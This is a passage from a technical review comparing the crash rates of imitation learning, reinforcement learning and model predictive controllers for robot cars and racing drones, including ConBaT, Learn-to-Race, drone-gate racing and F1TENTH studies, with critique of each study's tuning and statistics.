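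### A small car in an office

In the ConBaT task, a simulated MuSHR (a small robot car for research) drives through a map of a real office measuring about 30 by 70 metres. A LiDAR, or laser scanner, locates the nearest surface in 720 directions. The controllers set only the steering angle, so none could brake in front of a wall. Each controller had 128 runs, and a run ended at a collision or after 5,000 steps.

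The demonstrator was a search-based MPC that planned collision-free paths between random points in the office. The researchers also perturbed it slightly to produce crashes. The dataset contains 7,550 safe and 2,450 unsafe trajectories of about 110 steps each. A full test run was about 45 times as long as a demonstration.

The imitation learners were behaviour cloning, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and PACT. In GAIL, a second network learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the policy trains until the two are hard to tell apart. PACT is a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, and predicts the next action from recent observations and actions. The reinforcement learners were PPO, SAC and TRPO, a predecessor of PPO. The two safe-control methods were CPO and SABLAS, which learns safe control for systems whose equations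 are unknown.

ConBaT, the method that Meng and colleagues were proposing, is PACT with an added *critic*, a network $C$ that scores how safe a situation is. The critic trains on safe and unsafe trajectories. Its score should be positive in safe situations and negative at a crash, and should not fall too quickly:

$$
C(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,C(s_t), \qquad \alpha = 0.1.
$$

Here $s_t$ is the transformer's internal summary of the recent past. A score of 1 can fall no lower than 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two, so it has to start falling well before a crash. This condition comes from *control barrier functions*, which control theorists use to prove that a system stays within a safe set. ConBaT learns to satisfy the condition only approximately, so it has no such proof.

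A second critic, $C_f$, predicts the next score for the action $\hat a_t$ that PACT proposes. If the prediction is too low, ConBaT looks for a small correction $\Delta a$:

$$
\min_{\Delta a}\; \lambda\lVert \Delta a\rVert + \max\big(-C_f(s_t, \hat a_t+\Delta a),\,0\big).
$$

ConBaT is therefore an imitation learner with a learned safety filter. The controllers started from very different positions:

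| Controller | Observations | Prior knowledge and training | Tuning | Authors' own method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | LiDAR scan | Safe demonstrations | One setting listed | No |
| GAIL | LiDAR scan | Safe demonstrations and practice in the simulator | One setting listed | No |
| PACT | Scans and actions from 16 steps | Safe demonstrations | One setting listed | Earlier work by three of the five |
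| PPO, TRPO, SAC | LiDAR scan | About a million simulator steps each | One setting listed for each | No |
| MPC | Map of a 5-by-5-metre square around the car | A model of the car's motion | Grid search over settings | No |
| CPO, SABLAS | LiDAR scan | Practice in the simulator, with a minimum distance of 0.1 m | Adapted public code, about 12 hours of training each | SABLAS: earlier work by one of the five |
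| ConBaT | Same as PACT | Safe and unsafe demonstrations | Search over 50 settings of the correction | Yes |

### Collisions in the office

ConBaT had the lowest collision rate and the longest average run of all the controllers. It crashed in 23 of 128 runs (18.0%) and lasted 4,272 steps on average, while PACT crashed in 45 (35.2%) and lasted 3,453. This difference in crashes is unlikely to be due to chance in the test runs (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.003). The collision rates for MPC, behaviour cloning, GAIL and the reinforcement learners appear in a bar chart, not a table.

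The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Meng and colleagues replaced the transformer with other networks and repeated the training.

| Network | Collisions with imitation alone | Collisions with critic and correction |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (PACT and ConBaT) | 35.2% | 18.0% |
| Feedforward network | 34.4% | 28.9% |
| GRU, a recurrent network | 35.2% | 31.3% |
| LSTM, another recurrent network | 53.1% | 47.7% |

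The critic and its correction reduced collisions for all four networks. Each row compares policies with the same network and safe demonstrations, so the improvement can be attributed to what ConBaT adds. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the critic's design and how much from seeing crashes, because the policies trained by imitation alone never learned to avoid the unsafe examples. Among those policies, shown in the first column, switching only the network changed the collision rate by up to 19 percentage points, slightly more than the reduction from PACT to ConBaT.

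The size of that gain depended heavily on tuning. The researchers tried ten weights for the part of the training objective that stops the score from falling too quickly. The collision rate was 18% with a weight of 5, but between 63% and 91% with weights of 2 or less, much worse than PACT without any critic. They used these results to choose the weight, and reported the best of 50 settings for the correction. If they used the same 128 runs for the selection and the final result, the 18% is somewhat optimistic. They did no equivalent search for PACT, and the tables don't include the spread across training seeds.

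A simpler test shows that a model that never crashes on one track may still crash on another. On a two-dimensional race track where the car observed its distance and angle from the centre line, PACT crashed in all 128 runs and ConBaT in none. The same ConBaT model also had no crashes on a copy of Silverstone, but it crashed in 61.7% of runs on a copy of Austin. PACT crashed in every run on the Austin copy, even after further training on that track.

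### Why the office test cannot rank the three methods

SAC was the safest of the ordinary imitation and reinforcement learners. ConBaT's success rate was 9% above PACT's and 1% below SAC's when its critic learned from only 21 crashes instead of 2,131. If these differences are in percentage points, SAC crashed in about a quarter of its runs, fewer than PACT. With 106 crashes in its training data, ConBaT did better than SAC.

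SAC's advantage over PACT doesn't establish that trial and error is safer than imitation. SAC had practised for a million steps in the test simulator, while PACT learned from short recordings of someone else's driving. SAC's reward also matched the test closely. It received 0.1 points for each step without a collision and lost 3 points for a crash, so its whole task was to avoid collisions. The imitators, by contrast, copied a demonstrator that was driving towards goals. PACT did have an advantage in architecture, because it could use a history of 16 steps while SAC had a small feedforward network.

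The MPC result is even harder to interpret. The study used one predictive controller to produce the demonstrations and a different one in the comparison. The demonstrator planned across the mapped office. The tested MPC, built with the optimisation software CasADi, used the map only up to 2.5 metres ahead and to each side, and represented the walls as circles. Meng and colleagues tried horizons of three to ten steps and got the best result with ten, so a longer horizon might have been safer. They describe no terminal set for this controller. A car that can't brake needs room to turn, and a short plan can steer it into a narrow space that no later plan can get it out of.

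A longer horizon would have increased the MPC's computing time, which was already high. Its test took 35,580 seconds, against 580 for behaviour cloning, 565 for SAC and 852 for ConBaT. If this covers all 128 runs, or at most 640,000 steps, the MPC needed at least 56 milliseconds per step on average. The difference in speed comes from the methods themselves, though the exact ratio depends on the solver and the number of obstacles it has to consider. Training took over 24 hours for each of PPO, TRPO and SAC, and about eight hours for behaviour cloning.

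CPO and SABLAS also did worse than ConBaT, although both were designed for safety. Meng and colleagues suggest that the LiDAR data, with 1,440 numbers per scan, may have been too large for these methods to handle. The poor results may therefore reflect this combination of method and sensor more than constrained learning in general.

### Learn-to-Race

Herman and colleagues used a detailed simulator of full-size racing cars. An episode lasts three laps from a standing start, but ends early if at least two wheels leave the track or the car makes too little progress. The controllers trained on a model of Thruxton, a British circuit, and then drove on a track at Las Vegas. The researchers were promoting the simulator and its benchmark rather than a controller, and did not claim that their baselines were the best available.

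| | MPC | Imitation learning | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Position, speed and heading | Camera image and 30 sensor readings | Camera image, compressed to 32 numbers |
| Prior knowledge and training | Simplified car model, centre line of the track | 10,600 samples of the MPC's driving | About a million steps at Thruxton |
| Objective | Follow the centre line at 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) | Match the MPC's actions | Make progress, stay on the track and near its centre |
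| Tuning | Estimated car parameters, one published set of weights | Existing network, resized automatically | One published setting, then an hour of practice at Las Vegas |
| Authors' own method? | No | No | No |

Herman and colleagues report no figures for the imitation learner. They state only that the approach "did not yield good performance" in their experiments, so readers cannot tell whether the clone left the track at once or nearly completed a lap. Its training data amounts to about 18 minutes of driving at a steady speed near the centre line, so it probably contained few recoveries, like the kart recordings of Ross and colleagues. The MPC provided the demonstrations, so the clone's poor result shows that a usable MPC does not automatically give a usable clone.

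The study gives averages over three episodes for the other controllers. It includes expert human players and a controller that chose actions at random.

| | Human | MPC | SAC | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thruxton: share of three laps completed | 100% | 100% | 31.1% | 0.5% |
| Thruxton: average speed | 171.2 km/h | 45.1 km/h | 50.5 km/h | 11.9 km/h |
| Thruxton: trajectory admissibility | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
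| Las Vegas: share of three laps completed | 100% | 69.5% | 11.8% | 1.0% |
| Las Vegas: average speed | 114.2 km/h | 40.5 km/h | 22.1 km/h | 9.2 km/h |
| Las Vegas: trajectory admissibility | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

*Trajectory admissibility* is the study's safety measure,

$$
\alpha = 1-\sqrt{\frac{t_u}{t_e}},
$$

where $t_e$ is the length of the episode and $t_u$ the time with exactly one wheel off the track. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the one in ConBaT.) A score of 0.91 means that the car had one wheel off for about 0.8% of the time, and 0.95 means about 0.25%. Time with two wheels off doesn't count, because the episode ends at that point. The measure therefore misses the most serious failure in the task.

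At Las Vegas, ranking by admissibility makes SAC look safest, followed by the MPC and then the human experts, but ranking by completion reverses that order. SAC covered only about a third of the first lap, and Herman and colleagues report that it had learned to stop to stay on the track. The MPC got through about two of the three laps. The humans finished all three at nearly three times the MPC's speed, while cutting corners close to the edge.

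### What the racing test leaves open

The MPC went further than SAC on both tracks, but the study doesn't show that predictive control was the reason. The MPC received the car's exact position, while SAC had only a camera image. The MPC also drove at a fixed, cautious speed, while SAC had to learn how fast to take each bend. SAC's runs at Thruxton ended near a difficult slow section just before the finish line. A reinforcement learner with the same measurements and speed limit as the MPC might have completed the race.

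The MPC had handicaps too. Its designers didn't know the car's true parameters and assumed that acceleration was proportional to the throttle command, although they had noticed that the same command produced less acceleration at higher speeds. The controller penalised a position error of one metre no more than a speed error of 1 m/s. It planned only six steps ahead, or 7.5 metres if the steps were 100 milliseconds long, as in the dataset. Its optimisation problem limited the throttle and steering commands but didn't require the car to stay on the track. A hard limit of that kind is the main reason to expect MPC to drive safely, so the controller's failures at Las Vegas are weak evidence against MPC that has one.

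Three episodes are also too few to estimate failure rates precisely. The MPC completed all three of its races at Thruxton, but even if the races had been independent, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 63%. SAC covered almost exactly the same distance in each of its three episodes there, so together they probably tell us little more than one would. The results do show that this SAC policy could not finish a lap and that this MPC was unreliable on a new track.

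### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *BarrierFormer*, Chauhan and Garg (2026) compare their method with approaches based on reinforcement learning, MPC, diffusion models and transformers. The transformers tested may include imitation learners, since the paper discusses some that learn from demonstrations, such as PACT and ConBaT. Simulated robots had to reach a goal among obstacles that they could detect only within a limited range. Chauhan and Garg report that their method had a higher safety rate and made decisions faster than the existing approaches.

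BarrierFormer combines elements of all three methods. During training, a teacher solves an optimisation problem over several future steps, much like an MPC, and a transformer learns to reproduce the teacher's corrections to a basic controller. The robot then drives without the optimiser. The method is "model-free" in use, but the teacher relies on the simulator's dynamics, so the policy has indirect access to an exact model. If BarrierFormer did better than a standard MPC, that would show that this combination works well in the simulator, but it would not settle whether imitation is safer than prediction.

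Other recent work covers only reinforcement learning and MPC. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) compares a safe reinforcement learning policy with a planner that uses MPC to follow its path. On a real passenger car, the learned policy stayed farther from both the obstacle and the limit of stability.

*Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) includes imitation and reinforcement learning baselines, but no MPC baseline. The task is to regain control of a car whose rear wheels are sliding and steer it past an obstacle. In 500 test episodes, SAC succeeded in 19.0% and the paper's own combination of imitation and reinforcement learning in 81.8%. According to the paper, random actions almost never save a sliding car, so SAC had few successes to learn from. SAC had been the strongest of the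 ordinary learners in the ConBaT office, where every step without a collision earned a reward.

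## Is reinforcement learning safer than predictive control near a vehicle's physical limits?

A drone at full thrust has no spare thrust to correct a mistake, and a car whose tyres are already sliding can't turn much more sharply. Close to these limits, a short delay or a small error in the model can cause a crash. Drone racing is a demanding test because keeping any safety margin makes a controller slower. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning with two kinds of MPC on a race course, and reinforcement learning crashed far less often. Later studies, some of which gave the MPC explicit track limits, have produced more mixed results.

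### Three controllers on one course

The drone had to fly through seven gates in a fixed order as fast as possible. Two of the gates stood one above the other, so the drone had to dive to the lower one immediately after passing through the upper one.

The first MPC method, *trajectory tracking*, uses the fastest trajectory for the drone model, which takes hours to compute before the flight and gives a target state for every moment. During the flight, the MPC steers the drone towards these target states by minimising a quadratic cost like the one in safe-control-gym. The second method, *contouring control*, follows a planned path that doesn't specify when the drone should reach each point. Its MPC maximises the distance covered along the path, with a penalty for straying from it, so it can adjust the drone's speed during the flight.

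The reinforcement learning policy, trained with PPO, had no planned path at all. Its reward at step $k$ was

$$
r_k = \lVert g_k - p_{k-1}\rVert - \lVert g_k - p_k\rVert - 0.01\,\lVert \omega_k\rVert,
$$

where $g_k$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ the drone's position and $\omega_k$ its rate of rotation. A drone that gets 0.3 metres closer to the gate in one step earns 0.3 points, minus a small penalty for rotating. A collision costs 10 points and finishing the race earns 10.

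The two MPC controllers made their predictions with the same simple drone model that was used to train the policy. Song and colleagues then tested each controller, with a 40-millisecond delay, from 50 random starting positions in two simulators. The nominal simulator used the simple model with random changes to thrust and drag. The realistic simulator calculated the forces on the propeller blades in much more detail. The last test was on a real drone.

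| | Trajectory tracking (MPC) | Contouring control (MPC) | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal simulator: success rate | 44% | 76% | 100% |
| Nominal simulator: lap time | 4.92 s | 5.03 s | 5.14 s |
| Realistic simulator: success rate | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Realistic simulator: lap time | – | 5.34 s | 5.26 s |
| Real drone: success rate | 0% | 50% | 85% |
| Real drone: lap time | – | 5.54 s | 5.35 s |

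In the nominal simulator, the fastest controller also failed most often. A time-optimal trajectory uses all the available thrust, so a drone that falls behind it has no spare thrust to catch up. The real drone crashed immediately after launch when it used trajectory tracking.

The simulated differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Even the smallest, 76% against 100% in the nominal simulator, has a p-value of about 0.0002 in Fisher's exact test, although 50 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. The real flights are harder to judge because Song and colleagues don't report how many they flew. The smallest number that gives a success rate of exactly 85.0% is 20 flights, with three failures.

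The reinforcement learning policy was better prepared for the tests than the MPC controllers. The researchers measured the real drone's delay and simulated it during the policy's training. They also randomised drag and thrust in training, the two quantities that varied in the nominal test. The MPC controllers planned with fixed values for both. Some of the policy's advantage may therefore come from this preparation, which an MPC designer could partly match by compensating for the delay and keeping a safety margin.

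### The optimiser and the objective

Song and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out why reinforcement learning did better. In the first, they trained a new policy to minimise the same tracking cost as the MPC, with the same weights. The MPC tracked the trajectory more closely in both simulators, and its results varied less from run to run. Both controllers passed all the gates in the optimal lap time of 4.9 seconds with the nominal model, but both failed with the realistic one. Reinforcement learning was therefore the weaker optimiser in this experiment, and it did not protect against model mismatch.

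The second experiment kept the learning algorithm and changed the objective. One policy learned to track the time-optimal trajectory and another learned from the gate reward. The policy with the gate reward flew closer to the centre of the gates, kept a wider margin to their edges and passed all of them in both simulators, while the tracking policy failed in the realistic one. Neither policy trained with domain randomisation, so randomisation cannot explain the difference. Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning's advantage came from the better objective it could optimise, rather than from the optimiser itself.

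If a drone falls half a metre behind its timed trajectory just before a gate, the tracking cost penalises it for being late. The controller therefore steers it back towards the trajectory, and may cut the corner and hit the gate's frame. A policy trained with the gate reward has no timed trajectory to follow, so it flies to the gate from wherever the drone is.

The experiments do not fully test this explanation. The gate reward includes a collision penalty that the tracking cost lacks, so the wider margins could come from either the penalty or the change in timetable. The study also did not test an MPC with the gate objective. That objective does not suit the usual MPC solvers, which need a smoother function, because its target jumps to the next gate whenever the drone passes one.

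Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, built such an MPC with a method that needs no gradients. At every step, it generates 8,192 random variations of the previous plan, simulates each for 0.6 seconds and averages them, giving plans with a low cost far more weight. With the gate objective alone, the next gate could pull the drone away from the current one, so they added a penalty for straying from a nearby gate.

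In simulation, this MPC completed three laps of a track with a similar dive in 17.16 seconds, against a computed optimum of 16.52 seconds. So predictive control can pursue the task objective directly and still fly nearly as fast as possible. But Zhao and colleagues report no crash rates and used one drone model throughout, so they did not test whether the objective also protects an MPC against model mismatch. Their measurements give some reason to doubt that it does. On that track the drone missed the gate centres by 0.53 metres with the gate objective, compared with 0.35 metres when the same sampling method tracked a trajectory and 0.38 metres when it followed a path. Of the three, the gate objective had the largest error on one of the other two tracks and the smallest on the other. The wider margins that Song and colleagues observed may therefore depend on the collision penalty, or on training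 that accounts for the whole course instead of the next 0.6 seconds.

### Slower flight and walls around the gates

Trajectory tracking failed on the real drone only at full thrust. In earlier work that Song and colleagues cite, the same method succeeded in 100% of real flights when the trajectory was planned with less thrust than the drone could deliver. The lap then took 6.12 seconds, 14% longer than the learned policy's 5.35. The designers of the contouring controller had also slowed it to a 5.8-second lap to make it robust. The ranking in the table therefore applies at race pace. For an inspection or delivery drone that can fly more slowly, these results give no reason to expect fewer crashes from reinforcement learning. A learned policy trained to fly a 6-second lap might also reach 100%, but the study did not include one.

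Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024), in *MPCC++*, made MPC safer without slowing it down. They point out that the earlier contouring controller had no constraint against hitting a gate, only a larger penalty for leaving the path near the gates, which it weighed against progress. Their version surrounds the path with a tunnel that is wide between the gates and narrows to fit through them, and the drone can take any line inside it. For the terminal set, they use a lap through the gate centres that the drone could repeat forever, which has the same purpose as the standstill in the car example.

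They used the same course and type of drone as Song and colleagues, and their figures for reinforcement learning are identical to those in the earlier study. These are the results from real flights on this course:

| Controller | Success rate | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory tracking at reduced thrust | 100% | 6.12 s |
| Contouring control, as tested by Song and colleagues | 50% | 5.54 s |
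| Contouring control, tuned by Krinner and colleagues | 59.3% | 5.67 s |
| Contouring control with tunnel | 100% | 5.41 s |
| Contouring control with tunnel and learned model correction | 100% | 5.38 s |
| Reinforcement learning | 85% | 5.35 s |

With the tunnel, MPC was almost as fast as reinforcement learning and did not crash, but Krinner and colleagues averaged over only ten flights of three laps each. If the learned policy succeeded in 17 of 20 flights, the p-value for the difference is above 0.5, so these flights don't show that this MPC is safer. They do remove the main evidence that reinforcement learning is safer at this speed.

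The evidence that the tunnel itself prevents crashes is stronger. An automatic search tuned the controllers with and without the tunnel, over 600 simulated flights in each of three simulators. Between 53% and 70% of these flights ended without a gate collision when the controller had no tunnel, compared with at least 99.5% when it had one. Both versions used the same drone model and search method, so most of this improvement must come from the constraint and the simpler cost function it allows.

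The controller's perfect record does not guarantee that it is safe. Krinner and colleagues prove recursive feasibility for a tunnel with hard walls, but a real-time solver could not handle hard walls reliably. The proof doesn't cover the version they flew, which has soft walls that the drone can cross for a large penalty in the optimization. They also say that the controller took considerably more engineering than reinforcement learning, including work on delays and on cases where the solver found no solution. The learned model correction came from data recorded on the same course, so it may help less on other courses.

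*Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) describes the older contouring control and the version with the tunnel as more consistent than learned policies over repeated real flights. The older version's success rates of 50% and 59.3% are hard to reconcile with that claim.

Song and colleagues also flew a learned policy on a second, more powerful drone, whose maximum thrust was twelve times its weight. It reached 108 km/h and completed all 15 laps over five flights of three laps each. In one flight, an old battery lost enough voltage to slow the laps, but the drone still finished. On the same drone, trajectory tracking crashed, and contouring control missed gates even after an expert spent a long time tuning it. If the laps were independent, the 15 completed laps put the upper limit on the policy's failure rate at 18% per lap. If each flight counts as one test,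 the limit is 45% per flight. Krinner and colleagues did not test their tunnel on a drone this powerful, so the learned policy is the only one of these controllers with a record of safe flight at full thrust on such a drone.

### Small racing cars

The F1TENTH research platform allows similar tests on the ground, using cars about a tenth of full size. *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (Evans, Trumpp and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods in simulation on scaled-down copies of four Formula 1 circuits. The fastest method planned a racing line and followed it with a simple steering rule. Contouring MPC came second on every track, and reinforcement learning was clearly slower than both. On the Spanish circuit, their average laps took 35.9, 39.1 and 46.4 seconds, respectively.

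These lap times do not show that MPC is the better method, because the inputs were very different. The MPC and the racing-line controller received a map and the car's exact position, while the learned policy had only laser scans and its speed. It had also trained for just 50,000 steps, with a reward for choosing the same actions as the racing-line controller. The policy was therefore learning to copy a competitor that had much better information. (The benchmark had no imitation learner, although the survey in the same paper describes imitation as less robust than reinforcement learning in unfamiliar states.)

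The benchmark provides better evidence about how position errors affect the MPC's safety. Evans and colleagues varied the friction coefficient from 0.5 to 1.0, with higher values allowing the planner to take bends faster. The MPC completed laps at every value when given its exact position, but only up to 0.6 when it had to estimate its position from laser scans. The racing-line controller finished at all values with either input, which the researchers attribute to its lower speeds. An MPC that looks safe in a simulator with perfect position data may therefore crash at the same speed when it has to estimate its position.

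*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more even comparison on a real car. The track was 17 metres long and one metre wide, and a motion-capture system measured the car's position. The MPC used the same car model as the simulator in which the policy had trained. The researchers made its objective as similar to the policy's reward as they could, with a soft limit at the edge of the track. The policy, the MPC and an expert human driver each drove 20 laps. The driver had come fifth in a Polish championship for radio-controlled cars.

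| | Reinforcement learning | MPC | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest lap within the track | 5.561 s | 5.639 s | 5.847 s |
| Average lap | 5.768 s | 5.804 s | 5.939 s |
| Off-track error per lap | 0.00216 m·s | 0.00083 m·s | 0.01970 m·s |

The off-track error adds up how far the car is outside the track over time, measured here in metre-seconds. The policy's error is equivalent to being two centimetres outside for about a tenth of a second per lap, and the MPC's error was 2.6 times smaller. Czechmanowski and colleagues emphasise that their policy beat both the MPC and the human on lap time, but its average lap was only 0.036 seconds faster than the MPC's, well within the variation between laps. Both off-track errors are tiny, and the study covers one track and gives no spread for them, so it mostly supports the conclusion that the two controllers were about equally good.

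Design choices within reinforcement learning mattered more for safety than the choice between reinforcement learning and predictive control. The successful policy controlled how quickly the target speed of the wheels changed. A second policy set the wheel speed directly and performed about as well in simulation, but on the real car it often overshot the track's edge by more than 20 centimetres and could not complete ten laps without crashing. Domain randomisation had a smaller effect. Varying the friction more widely during training reduced the off-track error but made the laps slower. A policy trained with all of the car's parameters varied was slower and left the track more than one trained with only the friction varied.

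A policy can also learn on a real car. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues, 2025), a learned policy added corrections to the commands of a classical controller. After 20 minutes of training, its lap times were up to 11.5% faster than those of the best earlier classical controller. Hildisch and colleagues note that earlier learned controllers on real cars had consistently been slower than classical ones. The result is little evidence about which method is safer alone, because it measures speed and because, during training, a safety filter handed control back to the classical controller when the car pointed too far from its planned direction.

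### Recovering a car that is already sliding

Racing controllers try to stay just inside the limits of grip. In *Race to Recovery*, Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) studied what happens after a car has exceeded them. A small simulated car starts in a slide on a straight lane 2.2 metres wide and has to return to normal driving without its centre leaving the lane. To count as recovered, the car must, among other things, have a *sideslip angle* (the angle between where it points and where it is going) of at most 4 degrees, rotate at no more than 10 degrees per second and point within 5 degrees of the lane's direction.

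The researchers tested three types of controller from 294 starting states, with sideslip of up to 80 degrees and rotation of up to 745 degrees per second. The first, the *Stanley controller*, is a standard rule that steers according to the car's heading error and distance from the path, and keeps the speed constant. The second was an MPC with a simplified car model. The third was a policy that first learned to race on a slippery track, where it discovered drifting by itself, and then trained on recovery. Two other policies each had only one of these two stages of training.

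| Controller | All 294 states | The 38 states that Stanley recovers | The other 256 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| MPC | 43 | 34 | 9 |
| Policy trained on recovery only | 94 | 36 | 58 |
| Policy trained on racing only | 95 | 36 | 59 |
| Policy trained on racing, then recovery | 109 | 37 | 72 |

The best policy recovered from two and a half times as many states as the MPC. It still failed in 63% of the test states, but Ilie and colleagues had deliberately extended the range until no controller could recover from the most extreme ones, so the percentages are useful only for comparing controllers on this set. The study gives no spread across training seeds, so the advantage of racing first (109 against 94) is less certain than the advantage of all three policies over the MPC.

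The MPC had a serious handicap in this task. Its tyre model included only sideways forces, but braking or accelerating reduces the sideways force a tyre can deliver, and drivers use this effect to control a slide. The policies had trained in a simulator that modelled this effect. The MPC's objective also penalised sideways motion, which discourages drifting. Ilie and colleagues argue that the full tyre model takes too much computation for a real-time MPC. If so, part of the handicap is inherent to MPC. But they also cite model-based controllers that have drifted full-size cars, and they say they do not claim to beat the best drift-capable MPC.

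For that question they refer to earlier research, including the studies by Song and colleagues and by Czechmanowski and colleagues. Those two studies tested racing, not recovery, and in Czechmanowski's study the MPC left the track less often than the learned policy did. It is therefore still unknown whether a learned policy recovers from more slides than an MPC designed for drifting.

Ilie and colleagues also tested the best policy on a real one-tenth-scale car, with plastic covers on its tyres to reduce grip. They replayed recorded commands to put the car into one of three slides, then handed control to either the policy or the Stanley controller. In the easy slide, the policy recovered in all 30 runs and Stanley in 21. In the medium one, the policy recovered in 28 of 29 runs and Stanley in 4 of 30. In the hardest, the policy recovered in 15 of 30 runs and Stanley in none. These differences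 are too large to be due to chance, but the researchers did not run the MPC on the real car, so they compared the policy there only with a controller that steers without adjusting the car's speed.

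## Which learned controllers stay safe when speed, obstacles or track change?

A racing policy that never crashes in its final tests may still depend on details of those tests, such as the car's speed or the shape of one bend. In *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Autonomous Racing*, Hamilton, Musau and colleagues (2022) trained controllers by imitation and by reinforcement learning, then changed the conditions one at a time. Neither method was consistently safer.

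### One training track, four controllers

The researchers used a simulator of the F1TENTH car. Every controller had the same small network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, which received nine distances from a laser scanner and chose only the steering angle. The speed was constant, nominally 1 m/s in training. (The distances in the results correspond to about twice the stated speeds, so only the ratios between speeds are reliable.)

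Two of the controllers were clones of *pure pursuit*, which steers towards a point further along a given path, here the middle of the track. One clone learned from drives on the Porto track alone, and the other from drives on Porto, Walker and Barca. The other two controllers trained on Porto by reinforcement learning, one with SAC and one with its predecessor DDPG. Their reward was the distance gained along the middle of the track, with no penalty for collisions. The researchers trained at least three networks of each kind from different seeds and tested the best.

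Each controller had 30 runs per condition, and a run ended at a collision or after 60 seconds. The table gives the share of runs without a collision.

| Condition | Clone, one track | Clone, three tracks | DDPG | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porto, as in training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Porto at half speed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Porto at 1.5 times the speed | 93% | 97% | 0% | 80% |
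| Porto with traffic cones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Walker | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Barca | 83% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Testing on Porto alone would have missed the differences in safety between the four controllers. Walker and Barca were new to every controller except the three-track clone, so its perfect scores there show only that it could drive tracks it had already learned. A 60-second run covers just over half a lap of Barca, so a safe run there doesn't show that a controller can complete a full lap safely.

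### Why the ranking changes

At constant speed, a car can make more progress only by taking a shorter line. The reinforcement learning policies therefore cut corners and drove close to the walls, and on Porto they got 14 to 19% further than the clones, which copied the demonstrator's line through the middle of the track. A faster car travels further before each steering correction takes effect, and a car in the middle has more room for the resulting error. The difference in line probably also explains why both reinforcement learning policies crashed on Barca, where they hit the wall at one sharp bend by turning too early or not at all.

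The demonstrator, pure pursuit, followed a fixed path, and the recordings contained no obstacles, so even an accurate clone had no example of steering round a cone. SAC had not trained with cones either, but it had learned from the consequences of its own steering in many positions. The placement of the cones also happened to help SAC. The last one made it turn earlier, onto a better line, and its average distance rose from 144 to 183 metres. It might have done worse with the cones elsewhere.

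SAC and DDPG were trained with the same reward, so it cannot explain the differences between them. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that SAC collected more varied experience because its training objective rewards randomness in its actions, while DDPG only adds noise to the action its policy outputs. This fits the result with the cones but not the one on Walker, where SAC and the one-track clone failed at a junction that DDPG passed in every run. The study tested one network per method, so some of these differences may come from the training seed.

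The runs within a condition were also very similar. With the cones, the three unsuccessful controllers crashed after 40 to 42 metres on average, with a spread of less than a metre. DDPG crashed on Barca after 31.54 metres, with a spread of three centimetres. A score of 0% therefore means the controller could not pass one particular spot, and the 30 runs are weak evidence of how many such spots other tracks contain. At 1.5 times the speed, outcomes varied more, but the gap between 28 safe runs for the one-track clone and 24 for SAC could easily be chance.

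More recent work has found the same sensitivity to speed. *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025) trained a policy on 24 tracks with a top speed of 2 m/s. When Qiao, Li and colleagues retested the policy in *End2Race* (2025), it completed all four of their tracks at that speed but collided at even slightly higher speeds, so training on many tracks had not prepared it for a faster car.

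### The same controllers on a real car

Hamilton and colleagues then ran each controller ten times on a real car, for up to 60 seconds, on a track 13 metres long.

| | Average distance | Runs ending in a collision | Average bumps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, one track | 53.9 m | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Clone, three tracks | 5.8 m | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| DDPG | 2.0 m | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| SAC | 61.8 m | 0 of 10 | 4.7 |

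The three-track clone was the safest of the four in simulation, except with cones, but on the real track it crashed on the first lap of every run. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that its extra training data fitted it too closely to the simulated tracks, where a car can safely keep a metre away from the left wall. They did not test this explanation, for example by training several three-track clones from different seeds or by widening the real track.

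SAC never drove straight into the side of the track, but it scraped along it. The researchers counted these bumps separately because they did no damage and the F1/10 competition would have allowed them. In the simulation, the same contact counted as a collision and ended the run. The number of bumps varied so little (a spread of 0.67) that every run must have included at least one. Under the simulator's rule, SAC would have had no safe runs on the real track, and the one-track clone would have been the only safe controller.

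Reinforcement learning policies that never collide in simulation can also differ in safety in the real world. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), two learned drone racers had no collisions in simulation, but the one trained by racing against an opponent had a substantially lower collision rate in real flight.

### A demonstrator that drives close to the wall

An earlier study, *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Gros, Höller and colleagues, 2020), shows what happens when the demonstrator takes risks. It uses Racetrack, a pen-and-paper game on a grid. At each step, the player changes the car's velocity by −1, 0 or 1 in each of two directions, which gives nine possible actions. The car crashes if its path crosses a wall. In the "wet road" version, each change of velocity has a 10% chance of having no effect.

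The imitation learning policies copied actions from A*, a search algorithm that finds the path with the fewest steps. Some learned from about 100,000 recorded examples, and others used DAgger to add about 100,000 more. The reinforcement learning policy had a network of the same size and used deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action. The comparison used the best of several trained versions of each method across 10,000 runs from identical starting states.

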